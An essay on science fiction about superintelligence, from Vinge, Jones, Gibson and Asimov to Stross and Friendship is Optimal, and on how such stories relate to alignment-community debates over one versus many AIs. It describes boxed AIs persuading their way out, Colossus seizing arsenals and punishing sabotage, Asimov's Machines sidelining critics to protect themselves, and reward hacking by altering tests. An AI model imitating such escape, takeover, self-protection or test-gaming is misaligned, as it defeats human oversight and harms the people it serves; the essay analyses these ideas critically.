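Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They used to be able to put unimaginable beings millions of years in the future, but now their most careful forecasts ran into "an opaque wall" within a few decades, and they could not honestly write about what came after.

The essay came out a year after the novel, but Vinge had been discussing the idea in print since at least 1983. According to *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (Brown, 2017), Vinge's own best guesses led to a future that defied description, and he used the Zones to avoid it. They first appeared in his 1988 story "The Blabber". If superintelligence is physically impossible in some places, people there can have starships and thousands of years of history without anybody building a machine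 that ends the story. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, takes place in the Slow Zone, so its human traders and spider-like aliens don't have to worry about Powers.

The Zones are therefore nearly the opposite of Vinge's forecast, since the novels put Earth in the Slow Zone, where the event he expected by 2030 could never happen. He needed room for a plot, so he spread his superintelligences out and kept them away from people.

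The essay also helps explain why the barrier had to be physical. Vinge argued that locking up a superintelligence wouldn't work, even if it was only a human-level mind running very fast. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than its guards, it can do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and it will eventually come up with helpful advice that also leads to its release. This is more or less what happens at the Straumli laboratory. No guards enforce the Zones, so a Power can't get into the Slow Zone by persuading someone.

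Vinge also doubted built-in rules such as Asimov's Three Laws. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. This problem doesn't arise in Williams's novel because Prime Intellect has no competitors.

### How to write a mind you can't imagine

Even with the Zones, Vinge had to portray some Powers, and a writer can't simply work out what someone far more intelligent than himself would say. He mostly shows them indirectly, through rumours on the galactic network, Ravna's comparisons with animals, and what they do to other people. When the prologue enters the Blight's mind, the narrator complains that even an all-knowing viewpoint is inadequate, then offers human emotions as a rough translation.

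Old One speaks through Pham, which limits it to what a human mouth and brain can express. SF Encyclopedia notes that Pham has to lose this connection before he can become a believable human character. Pham regains some of the connection at the end. While revising the death scene, Vinge worried about the usual weakness of putting readers inside a godlike character. He settled on a comparison in which Pham and Old One stand on a beach with stars for sand, watching the sea come back.

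Slashdot's 2003 review of *A Fire Upon the Deep* criticizes the Powers, and even the Blight, for having too human a point of view. Vinge had already answered this in his working notes, where he wrote that if a Power seems comprehensible, that is only an appearance it creates for whoever it is talking to. This is clever, but it would excuse any amount of human-sounding dialogue. It also means that readers can't learn much about a Power's real motives from what it says, including Old One's claim that Powers normally cooperate.

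The same difficulty affects the book's picture of the Transcend. Vinge can show that several Powers exist and that one kills others, but not how they make agreements or why those agreements hold. A reader would need to know this to judge whether many such minds could live together without the Zones.

### One mind or many?

The 1993 essay doesn't predict whether the world will end up with one superintelligence or several. Vinge expected many competitors before the Singularity. He thought a ban on superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first, even if every government feared them, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages. He didn't say whether the winner of that race would stop the others. He imagines a universe filled with "benevolent gods", but treats this as a lovely dream.

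Vinge also passed on a rule he credited to I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He liked it but said most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. The rule makes more sense in his novel's galaxy than in CelestAI's, because a Power that suspects there is something above it has at least some reason to set a good example, and a singleton that knows it has no superiors has no such reason.

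Vinge's main suggestion about the minds themselves was that they might become difficult to count. He distinguished a mind that runs faster from one that is better in kind, and pointed out that a dog's mind wouldn't reach human insight just by running for a thousand years. He expected the better kind of mind to be a society of many parts, some as capable as a human being. Such minds could exchange information far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge pieces of themselves, growing or shrinking to suit each problem.

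People can tell where one person stops and another begins because so little information passes between them. Vinge thought that superhuman minds might need a new rule for telling them apart, perhaps based on how much information flows across a connection. Two machines joined by a slow link might then count as two minds until someone installed a faster link, which could make them one.

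## In which stories do many minds become one, or one become many?

Vinge suggested that a faster link might turn two machines into one mind. D. F. Jones had already told a version of that story in a 1966 novel, in which the two machines belong to enemy governments. In other stories, the number of minds in charge changes because one superintelligence kills its only equal or a single mind breaks apart. Isaac Asimov, writing earlier than any of them, kept his four machines separate but had them run the world as if they were one.

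### Two machines built to fight each other

Jones's *Colossus* is set in the second half of the twenty-second century, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*. The scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer to run the nuclear defences of the United States of North America. Soon after he switches it on, Colossus announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* describes how the two exchange information, develop mathematics beyond anything humans know, and start making decisions together. The governments become frightened and cut the link, and the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it.

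If a machine's job is to prevent a nuclear attack, the surest way to do it is to come to terms with the only other mind that can order one. The two hostile machines did so, in what had looked like a textbook multipolar world. Each government had presumably counted on its own machine to hold off the other, and once the machines agreed, neither government had any weapons left to oppose them.

The governments try sabotage instead. *Colossus (novel)*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that Colossus notices someone has tampered with a warhead and detonates the warhead in its silo. It then punishes the North Americans by firing a Soviet missile, which it now also controls, at Los Angeles. Colossus announces that it controls the world and orders Forbin to build an even better computer on the Isle of Wight, forcing the residents to leave. It tells Forbin that he will come to respect and even love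 Colossus. Forbin answers "Never!", and the book ends with the word "Never?"

The sequels give Colossus a rival on Mars. At the end of the second book, people disable Colossus with Martian help, but it comes back during the third, when the Martians turn out to want Earth's oxygen. Forbin dies destroying the device that collects it, and Colossus and the Martians then agree on a slower supply that won't disrupt human life. Even if Colossus commands everyone on Earth, it isn't a singleton if it can't overrule the Martians. It remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves, though presumably Colossus decides when they have.

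### A merger that one side resists

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a special police force exists to stop AIs from making themselves smarter. The Tessier-Ashpool family has two AIs. Wintermute plans and acts in the outside world, but it has no personality of its own and has to appear to people as someone they know. Neuromancer has a personality and can preserve other people's. Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned them, gave Wintermute a compulsion to merge with Neuromancer.

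Wintermute can't do this alone. Somebody has to speak a password at a terminal in the villa, and Wintermute's design prevents it from knowing the word. The people it recruits include Case, a washed-up hacker who must break through the software defences, and Molly, a mercenary who must reach the terminal. When the police who regulate AIs arrest Case, Wintermute kills them.

Neuromancer doesn't want to merge. It traps Case on a simulated beach with his dead girlfriend, hoping he will stay, but he leaves and the merger goes ahead. The new mind tells Case that it is now the whole of the matrix, the worldwide computer network. When he asks what difference this makes, it more or less says that nothing has changed. It has found another mind of its own kind, in signals from Alpha Centauri, and seems more interested in that.

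Whether the new mind is a singleton depends on what it could do if anybody opposed it, and the novel ends before anybody does. By *Count Zero* (1986), set some seven years later, that mind is gone. Hackers meet several beings in the network who present themselves as voodoo gods and strike bargains with people. In an abandoned Tessier-Ashpool station in orbit, another remnant assembles little boxes from the family's old belongings. It says that it was once everywhere, but that this time broke.

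Gibson gives a cause only in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), where the mind's centre fails and its pieces scatter after it becomes aware of its counterpart at Alpha Centauri. It seems reasonable that two systems with different designs, joined by burglars against the wishes of one of them, might not hold together. But the pieces aren't simply Wintermute and Neuromancer again, and the books never explain why meeting an alien would break a mind into gods.

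Gibson's version differs from the end of Prime Intellect's rule in that his fragments survive separately instead of all failing together, and they remain powerful enough that people seek their help. A reader who stopped after the first book would count it as a story in which one mind ends up with the whole network.

### Four Machines that take each other's word

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which four enormous computers, the Machines, each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried because small things are going wrong. World Steel is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is doing badly. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about 0.001% of output to just under 0.1%. That is still very low, but the Machines aren't supposed to make mistakes.

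Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent taking orders from a computer. Several of those involved in the mishaps are members, and he thinks they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions. He wants to ban the group, but Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that a ban won't work and isn't needed.

She explains that disobedience doesn't free anyone from the Machines' control, because they use each executive's departure from their instructions as data for the next problem. Suppose a steel manager always makes 5 per cent more than the Machine tells him to. To get 100,000 tons, it asks for about 95,238, and his extra 5 per cent makes up the difference.

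If she is right, the errors are deliberate. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so their version of the First Law forbids them to harm humanity or to let it come to harm. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than almost anything else, so they protect themselves by nudging opponents out of positions where they could do damage. One factory owner goes out of business and becomes an engineer at the plant that replaced his. The engineer in charge of the canal takes the blame for a cave-in and resigns, protesting that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time.

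Asimov never shows the four Machines negotiating or exchanging messages about their plans. Calvin says that each bases its decisions partly on the assumption that the other three have decided correctly. They also share a goal, rather than each serving its own region. The official in charge of Europe says her Machine recommends that Europe be an economic appendage of the Northern Region, which it would be unlikely to do if its goal were to put Europe first.

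The four Machines come close to Bostrom's odd case of a singleton with nobody in charge, where shared values take the place of a ruler. Calvin says that nobody can stop them, because they control the economy absolutely. Four Machines might catch a fault in one of them if they checked each other's work, but they rely on each other's answers. Calvin points out that if one were faulty, the others would build on its false answers and go wrong as well.

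Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, though one based on a lifetime of working with robots. Her best clue is a Machine's reply to Byerley's staff that the matter "admits of no explanation". She thinks the Machine has an explanation but won't give it because the truth might make people unhappy. The theory's larger weakness is that it can explain any mistake as part of the plan, so it would also have fit if the canal had been early.

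### Two people who understand each other perfectly

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is about enhanced humans rather than machines. Leon Greco, who designs holograms, is in a deep coma until doctors give him hormone K, a drug that restores damaged neurons. According to David's Book World, the drug also unexpectedly makes him more intelligent. After further doses he easily escapes the CIA and starts redesigning his own mind. Then he notices a pattern in the stock market and realises that somebody put it there for him to find. It was Reynolds, another patient, who began the treatment a couple of weeks before him.

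Greco and Reynolds admire what the other has become, and no one else alive could follow their conversation, but they can't agree on what intelligence is for. Greco wants to understand the patterns in everything, including himself, and regards ordinary people as mostly irrelevant. Reynolds wants to save the world and is already arranging to steer it. Each could wreck the other's plans, so neither can safely leave the other alone.

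Greco and Reynolds fight by trying to disrupt each other's minds and bodies. Reynolds wins because he has already arranged for Greco to come across a series of sights and sounds, each harmless in itself. A single spoken word then makes Greco's memories of them form a pattern that destroys his mind.

Early in the story, Greco designs an advertisement showing two interlocking gears and dismisses it as a trite metaphor for cooperation. *BALOTC 3*, a commentary on the story, connects this scene with the last act, when Greco interlocks with Reynolds. But gears mesh because an engineer cut them to fit, and nobody designed these two men to work together.

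In Chiang's story, two highly intelligent men fight, although people often expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a bargain that is better than fighting. Intelligence helps each man predict the other, and neither likes what he predicts. It also makes a surprise attack very effective, so waiting is dangerous. The story would go differently if either man could commit to leaving the other's work alone. Even then, Reynolds would have to worry about the next patient, because one death doesn't destroy the recipe for hormone K.

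### A god with one commandment

Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) has one superintelligence at the beginning and one at the end, but the number of human powers living under it changes. The Eschaton emerges from Earth's computer networks in the twenty-first century and promptly removes about nine-tenths of the population, scattering them over many planets. In a message, it tells them that it isn't their god and forbids them to violate causality, for instance by travelling into the past, anywhere that this could affect its own history. Otherwise they can govern themselves as they like, and one group chooses something like tsarist Russia.

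The Eschaton made its one law to protect itself. The law forbids altering the past, because someone who did that could stop the Eschaton from ever existing, and this is the only kind of attack it couldn't respond to afterwards.

The tsarist society, the New Republic, tests the law by sending a battle fleet on a looping course through time to reach a threatened colony early. The Eschaton doesn't have to show itself, because Martin Springfield, an engineer secretly working for it, tampers with the flagship's drive so that the fleet loses its head start. This is a mild response from the Eschaton, which is prepared to wipe out whole civilisations for breaking the law.

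The Eschaton is about as clear an example as fiction offers of Bostrom's background ruler, though it has interfered with people in more than this one matter. It began by deporting billions of them without asking. In the sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), members of a totalitarian movement worship a god that doesn't exist yet and hope it will replace the Eschaton.

### Many minds and very little room for people

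Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is a better candidate for a world where several superintelligences appear and nobody wins. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, recommends it to people who expect AI to improve gradually while competing powers keep each other in check. The post describes this future as unlikely. It criticizes people who expect such a future for mostly picturing the early, comprehensible part, and credits Stross with at least following the story to its end.

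In the novel, growth in computing power is spread so widely that no single owner pulls ahead. By the fourth decade of the century, the Sun's planets hold a thousand trillion processors, each about a tenth as powerful as a human brain, and the number doubles roughly every seven and a half months. Corporations become self-aware and start preying on one another. By the eighth decade, the solar system has about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species, including upgraded animals. The most advanced minds, which humans call the Vile Offspring, dismantle the inner planets to build shells of computers around the Sun.

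In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, humanity loses control without being conquered. A system called Economics 2.0 replaces capitalism because it allocates resources better, and people can't take part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Then the Vile Offspring, humanity's posthuman successors, start to need the matter people live on. Refugees gather in balloon cities in Saturn's atmosphere, where the law reflects what they have been through. It forbids founding a limited liability company and forcing anyone into a group mind.

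The survivors' descendants live around brown dwarfs, dim objects too small to burn as ordinary stars. In *Survivor*, the novel's last chapter, Stross (2005) writes that there seem to be advantages to not being too intelligent. According to the post, these advantages probably wouldn't last, because people living around a brown dwarf couldn't defend themselves if even one of the greater minds wanted to claim all available matter.

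In *Accelerando*, these minds don't want to leave home. A commenter on *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* recalls that a mind that moved away from the fastest connections, even briefly, would fall hopelessly behind. A probe sent to another star would arrive after the economy had changed a billion times, so nobody would pay for one.

The same commenter doesn't believe this and proposes a way around it. A very short-sighted investor could buy a claim on a distant star if another investor would buy it a moment later, and so on down a long chain until somebody collected. That works in a stable market, but in Stross's solar system each new economic system makes the last one obsolete, so a claim that has to survive a billion revolutions might be hard to sell. A better objection is that the last chapter mentions galaxy-sized intelligences in the distance, so somebody evidently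 did expand.

Stross commented on the post that the book was much less optimistic than it had assumed. He wrote that the narrator is Aineko, a superintelligent AI that looks like the Macx family's robot cat because it finds people easier to manipulate when it resembles a pet. Aineko isn't benevolent, and the human "survivors" at the end are simulations it is running for its own reasons.

This affects whether the ending has one superintelligence or many. In the last chapter, Aineko visits the family and tells them that it broke up Manfred and Pamela's marriage because a contented Manfred did less useful work. It wants to run a copy of him to check whether it can trust a message, and then destroy the copy. A child kills the cat's body, and Manfred concludes that Aineko provoked the attack to give everyone a satisfying sense of having got rid of it. Taken at face value, the chapter shows one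 powerful mind among many letting the family go. On Stross's account, they haven't left, and Aineko rules absolutely over everybody in the chapter, while other superintelligences exist outside. That would make Aineko rather like a Culture Mind aboard its own ship, except that the passengers aren't free to leave.

The chapter allows this reading but doesn't require it, and Stross offered it about twenty years later. Either way, having many superintelligences hasn't put humans in charge of anything. Another LessWrong post, *Nice-ish Smooth Takeoff Probably Kills Us in a Few Decades*, guesses that even in a smooth transition with somewhat kind machines, most biological humans would die within ten to eighty years, or would die out or give up their humanity sooner than they would like.

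### A newer story with one god

*Tomas Bjartur* (2026), a LessWrong profile, ranked Bjartur near the top of the genre when he had been writing fiction for only about a year. His story "The Elect" seems to have a single ruler throughout. The narrator addresses people who have spent their lives in simulated worlds full of creatures that "He" designed to fascinate them.

Readers' comments describe a family whose members have withdrawn from human company to different degrees. One of them, Eliot, cares more about the "shadows" made for him than about any real person. Michael, who is in prison, believes that everybody will eventually do the same, and wants to remake the world to prevent it, sacrificing trillions of minds. His view is close to Caroline's argument about pleasure stimulation in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which one reader brings up. In the family's story, private worlds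 multiply, each with perhaps only one real person, and all of them depend on the same god.

In "Customer Satisfaction Opportunities", a lighter Bjartur story, instances of an AI become alike without having to agree on anything, much like Asimov's Machines. The AI watches a restaurant's security cameras and keeps being reset. Each new instance turns into the same swooning romantic narrator because its makers trained it on a huge amount of romance fan fiction.

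### The count before and after

| Story | At the start | Event | At the end | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Two machines | They link up and take over both arsenals | One | Joint control prevents war |
| The *Colossus* trilogy's last book | No machine ruling Earth, since Colossus is disabled | Martians want Earth's oxygen, and Colossus comes back | Colossus and the Martians | Neither simply gets its way |
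| *Neuromancer* | Two AIs, among others | People unlock the merger | One mind across the network | Wintermute's maker gave it the compulsion |
| *Count Zero* and its sequel | One | It breaks apart | Several | Contact with an alien counterpart |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Four Machines | They steer the economy and sideline opponents | Four, acting as one | They share a First Law that covers all humanity |
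| "Understand" | Two enhanced men | Reynolds destroys Greco | One | Their aims are incompatible |
| *Singularity Sky* | One | It scatters humanity and bans time travel | One, above many human states | It is protecting its own past |
| *Accelerando* | None | Computing power spreads through the solar system | Very many | Nobody gains by leaving the centre |

Four of these stories start with at least two comparable minds and finish with a single one, or with four that are effectively one. We can't infer from this how common such endings are, because the table favours stories in which the number changes, and a merger or a duel makes a better plot than a thousand years of stalemate. The stories do show that a writer can begin with equally strong rivals and plausibly end with a single ruler. Equality even makes it easier for Colossus and Guardian to merge, because neither has to worry that the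 other will absorb it.

The mergers and near-mergers mostly depend on machines trusting each other more than they trust people. Each of Asimov's Machines accepts the other three's answers as correct, but treats a human executive's behaviour as an error to predict and cancel out. Colossus and Guardian have less reason to trust each other at first, but their governments keep trying to disconnect or disarm them, and neither machine tries this on the other. Greco and Reynolds have no common enemy, because ordinary people are no threat to either of them, so each has only the other to fear.

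*Neuromancer* is the exception because its merger requires no trust between the two AIs. Wintermute can't help wanting it, and Neuromancer can't block it. But humans have to break in and say the password. Jones's machines also need people to connect them, and Forbin's side does so because Colossus asks.

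## What evidence is there that these stories shaped views in the AI alignment community?

Many people who work on AI alignment grew up reading science fiction, and some of it probably affected their thinking, but it is hard to show that a particular story did. Someone who loves *Friendship is Optimal* and expects a single AI to take over may have got that expectation from the story, or may love the story because it matches what they already expected.

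Evidence of influence comes in four strengths, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a person read the work | It could have influenced them | They may have forgotten it or disagreed with it |
| Citing: they use it to make a point | They find it a handy illustration | They may have held the view first |
| Testimony: they say it changed their mind | They believe it influenced them | People misremember why they believe things |
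| Measurement: a survey or experiment finds an effect | Readers differ from similar people who haven't read it | In a survey, people who already hold the view may be likelier to pick up the book |

A story can also get someone interested in AI without affecting whether they expect one superintelligence or many. Suppose Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, set in a galaxy with many superintelligent Powers, leads a student to switch from physics to AI safety, but she ends up expecting one machine to control everything. Most of the good evidence about science fiction's influence concerns people's interest in AI rather than their views on how many superintelligences there will be.

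### A sentence on page 47

The clearest testimony is *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing list message by Yudkowsky (1998). He had grown up wanting to upload himself, walk through his favourite science fiction worlds and build his own planet. Then, on page 47 of a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he read that human history would reach a singularity, where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

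His later career supports this account. He published an essay on the Singularity within a few months, though by 1998 he thought large parts of it were wrong, and he later co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But the sentence that affected him seems to come from Vinge's own commentary in the book, not from one of the stories. If so, an argument changed his mind, and he happened to find it in a book of fiction.

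The message also has nothing to do with whether there would be one superintelligence or many. Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers" would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He had come to think they might do it simply for efficiency, even if people were no threat, and that worry would be much the same however many Powers there were.

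Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* makes a broader claim for Vinge. It argues that his essays of 1983 and 1993 contain basically every concept that AI engineers and rationalists still argue about, and that his fiction is what really made him the father of the Singularity. Vinge's ideas do overlap with theirs, but that doesn't show where today's researchers got them. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and researchers could have learned about it from him or from Yudkowsky's essays without reading a novel.

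Fiction also appears in the field's accounts of its own history. A timeline of ideas about AI risk by Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one. It traces the idea that human values are complex and easy to misstate to Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines that must serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The timeline is good evidence that people in the field cite fiction. The danger in Williamson's story is close to the one in Prime Intellect's First Law, but it concerns the machines' goals rather than how many machines are in charge.

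### The Sysop

By March 2000 Yudkowsky favoured a single superintelligence that would oversee everything. He argued for it on the Extropians list, a discussion group for people who hoped technology would transform human life. He called it the Sysop, an old term for the person who runs a computer system and decides what its users may do. He wanted people to think of it as an operating system instead of an enemy, though one sceptic replied that an operating system could also be an enemy.

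Yudkowsky argued for a "trusted Sysop Mind" mostly by comparing odds. If a thousand people each wanted to become a Power, they could upload, grow on separate hardware and fight in space. He thought it was probably physically impossible to synchronise them all, so there would be a fight, and each would have a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. He put the chance that a Sysop Mind would work at perhaps 30 per cent, which is three hundred times as high.

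He meant the numbers only as illustrations, but his argument assumes that one contestant survives and the other 999 lose. If there is also a chance *q* of a stalemate in which everybody survives, each person's chance of survival becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)/1000. This exceeds the Sysop's 30 per cent once *q* is above about 0.299, so the case for a single overseer depends on a lasting stalemate being fairly unlikely.

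A list member called sayke raised that possibility, along with mutually assured destruction and fleeing to Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky replied that not even Andromeda would be far enough to escape a Power, and that the threat of mutual destruction wouldn't work with nanotechnology, let alone with Minds. He added that if the Powers did turn out to be capable of a stalemate, the Sysop could set everyone free with a clear conscience.

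"Power" looks like Vinge's word and "Mind" may be Banks's, which suggests that Yudkowsky had read them, or at least had picked up their terms from people who had. But he doesn't argue from either author's stories. If he did take the Powers from Vinge, he left out that in *A Fire Upon the Deep* many Powers share the Transcend and, according to Old One, usually gain more by cooperating. Banks's Minds offer even less support for the idea of a single overseer.

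Yudkowsky didn't treat the Sysop as settled policy either. In December 2001 he called it a prediction, not a decision, and said that the first friendly superintelligence would work out whether anyone needed such a thing. He discussed it so that he could say there was no known unsolvable problem between people and the Singularity. The idea was still prominent. In September 2000 a member of the list complained that he kept pelting them with redundant descriptions of how wonderful the Sysop would be. A forwarded message shows that in October 2000 SL4, a second mailing list Yudkowsky had started, was using an internet domain named after the Sysop Mind.

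Yudkowsky's opponents borrowed from fiction as well. In June 2002, Eugen Leitl told him that any self-improving AI that took off would by default be a Blight. Readers of Vinge would have recognized this as a superintelligence that murders its equals, so Leitl could invoke it without showing that a real one would resemble it. Yudkowsky immediately challenged the word "defaulted". In November 1999, another list member had predicted one big AI, "a distributed HAL", rather than many. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a single spaceship, so the list member had added the idea of distribution himself. He based his prediction on biology, reasoning that living things try to preserve themselves and so an AI would try to harness every resource it could.

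In all these cases the writer cites a story but seems to have held the view already. The more basic disagreement was about speed, because a leader who improves very quickly gives rivals little time to catch up. In 2000 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher designing a system called Webmind, seemed to expect a friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him either that it would happen very fast or that designers should prepare for that case. In 2003 Goertzel called this the key division in the whole discussion. Some people thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, based on a radical insight in AI design and a system that was good at improving itself. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which people approach true AI gradually.

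*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a 2008 exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. Both drew their evidence from economics and history. People don't always know where their intuitions come from, so novels may still have had some influence. But the debate does show that the people who disagreed most about polarity had other reasons for their views, and they gave each other those reasons.

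### When people could have read *Prime Intellect*

The Sysop and Prime Intellect are each a single machine that watches over everybody and prevents harm, but Williams's novel probably didn't inspire the Sysop. Williams finished the novel in 1994 and didn't put it online until 2002, two years after Yudkowsky was defending the Sysop. It couldn't have suggested the idea unless somebody on the list had seen the manuscript.

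Yudkowsky and Williams were both reacting to Asimov. In July 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Asimov's Laws were "a really, really bad idea" for real machines, and pointed to his own long technical document on AI design for the reasons. Williams had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier in a book that almost nobody had read.

The novel found readers quickly once it was online. Williams recalled that he was still receiving hundreds of e-mails about it a few months later, and the technology news site Slashdot gave it eight out of ten in a February 2003 review. But nobody knows how many of those early readers worked on AI or later joined the alignment community. A LessWrong reader brought up Caroline's argument when discussing Bjartur's "The Elect", so people there still cite the book, at least as a picture of where private pleasures might lead.

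The easiest influence to document is the alignment community's effect on how Williams explained his own novel, rather than the novel's effect on the community. In his essay on the Singularity, Williams noted that since 1994 a number of people had begun planning for the kind of transition the novel depicts. He adopted their terms, describing Lawrence as a "seed AI" programmer who gets "friendliness" wrong, and said that Lawrence had worked without knowing about their recent research on goal systems.

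### From Yudkowsky to the ponies

With *Friendship is Optimal*, the community's ideas came before the story. Iceman, who wrote it, describes himself in his LessWrong comments (*All of iceman's Comments + Replies*) as a long-time donor to MIRI. CelestAI, which follows a nice-sounding goal to the letter, is the sort of machine Yudkowsky had spent years warning about. Even its treatment of alien planets matches the fear in his 1998 message that a superintelligence might use people for their atoms even if it did not see them as a threat.

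Iceman's story is poor independent support for the idea that one AI will take over, because Iceman took its picture of AI from Yudkowsky's essays. A LessWrong reader might become more confident in that future after finding it in both the essays and the story, but they would have read the same argument twice.

Iceman's retelling could still affect readers. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky about his own fiction in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky answered that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". If he is right, Iceman's story might make readers feel what it is like to argue with something that already knows how the argument will end. That could make a risk seem more real to someone who had accepted it only in the abstract, though it would give them no further reason to think it likely.

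Gwern, a well-known independent writer on AI, reports that the story split its readers about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a dystopia. Under one of Iceman's comments, a LessWrong member wrote that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome and that he could live with it. Another said that the comment had finally led him to read the story. *varieties of doom* uses Equestria as a worked example. These examples show that people read and cited the story, but they concern what life under one ruler would be like, not whether there will be one.

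### Why Iceman took it back

In 2023 Iceman published an essay saying he no longer stood by the story as a forecast. He had come to think that the picture of AI he had taken from Yudkowsky did not match real AI systems. CelestAI is an agent, meaning something that pursues goals through its actions, and he thought no existing AI system was one.

Iceman makes a similar case in his LessWrong comments. He says MIRI expected AI to have a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and to improve itself very fast. CelestAI fits that description. The systems that arrived instead came from deep learning, in which engineers show a network a huge number of examples and adjust it slightly after each batch. Iceman didn't think these systems looked likely to rapidly become far more capable, or that this kind of training looked likely to produce a machine that behaves well only until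 it is strong enough to turn on its makers.

Several people disputed this. One asked for evidence that MIRI had ever made the prediction about utility functions, and another pointed out that MIRI had run a research programme on machine learning. A third objection was that an intelligence explosion, if one happens at all, can't happen until AI systems can develop their own code without close help from a skilled programmer. They couldn't do that when Iceman was writing, so the lack of an explosion by then was very weak evidence that one wouldn't happen later. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which makes his observation even less reassuring.

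Iceman also wanted a stricter standard of proof, writing that computer security experts expect a working demonstration before they take a threat seriously. A commenter asked how this fitted with cryptographers already holding a conference about quantum codebreaking in 2006, when the best demonstration was a quantum computer factoring 15 into 3 and 5. That seems a good reply, since some threats are worth preparing for before anyone can demonstrate them. Still, people can check the mathematics behind quantum codebreaking, and a novella contains nothing comparable to check. By Iceman's standard, his own story gave little reason to expect CelestAI.

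One of Iceman's comments is directly about polarity. Yudkowsky has written about a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would prevent anybody from building a dangerous AI. Iceman took this to mean seizing full control of the future without asking for people's consent, and thought everyone would rationally ally against whoever tried it. No such alliance forms in *Friendship is Optimal*, because CelestAI wins people over one at a time and never gives them a common reason to fight. Iceman doesn't draw this comparison, though, or credit the story with changing his view of pivotal acts.

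(He hasn't given up on CelestAI entirely. In a comment that seems at least half a joke, he argues that it is likelier than the paperclip maximizer, the alignment community's standard example of a machine with a pointless goal, because more people would try to build it.)

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* makes a related criticism of the community as a whole. It attributes many very high estimates of extinction risk to a culture in which people could barely conceive of an advanced AI that wasn't a perfectly rational paperclip maximizer. It argues that they should be less afraid now that they have seen other kinds, though it accepts that current systems might have hidden goals or that people might lose control of AI in some other way.

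### Agents after all?

The claim that no AI system is an agent now looks outdated. *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) describes Moltbook, a website where large numbers of AI agents talk to each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that much of the internet will soon feel like walking in on a hundred thousand aliens deep in conversation. He also asks what happens when models that anyone can download become good enough to run such agents. Companies would then have no control over the agents, and their numbers would depend only on the available computing power.

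There is also evidence that training can give a model something like a goal. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for scoring well on tasks, and some models find ways to raise the score without doing the work. For example, a model may alter the tests that are supposed to check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model behaves somewhat as if it wants a high score, though this doesn't prove that it does.

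Researchers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to agency. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) argued that a system's goal-oriented behaviour is a property of its training, and that people who can't understand an algorithm shouldn't mistake its complexity for desires. *a case for llms as self predictors* takes the opposite view of language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time. It treats each piece as an action. A model predicts what will happen, and its output changes what happens next, which changes the input it then receives, much as a thermostat changes the temperature it then reads. On this view, a system can be an agent even though its makers designed it only to predict.

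Whether the systems have desires matters less to Iceman's retraction than whether they pursue goals, and many now do. That removes one of his reasons for dismissing CelestAI. The rest of the story still doesn't match current AI, because nobody writes a modern model's goal in a sentence, as Hanna did, and Moltbook has many agents rather than the single one that runs Equestria.

### Technology executives and the Culture

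Banks's best-known admirers run technology companies. Boucher and McAvan collect what several of them have said about his books in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*.

| Person | Connection with Banks | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | Called him a huge personal favourite, when Amazon was trying to make a Culture television series | Reading |
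| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Picked *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015 | Reading |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | Calls himself a utopian anarchist of Banks's kind, and named his family office Excession | Citing |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Uses *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | Citing |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Has called the books formative, and the best picture of a future after human-level AI | Close to testimony |
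| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Commentators often compare his company's vision to the Culture | None from Altman himself |

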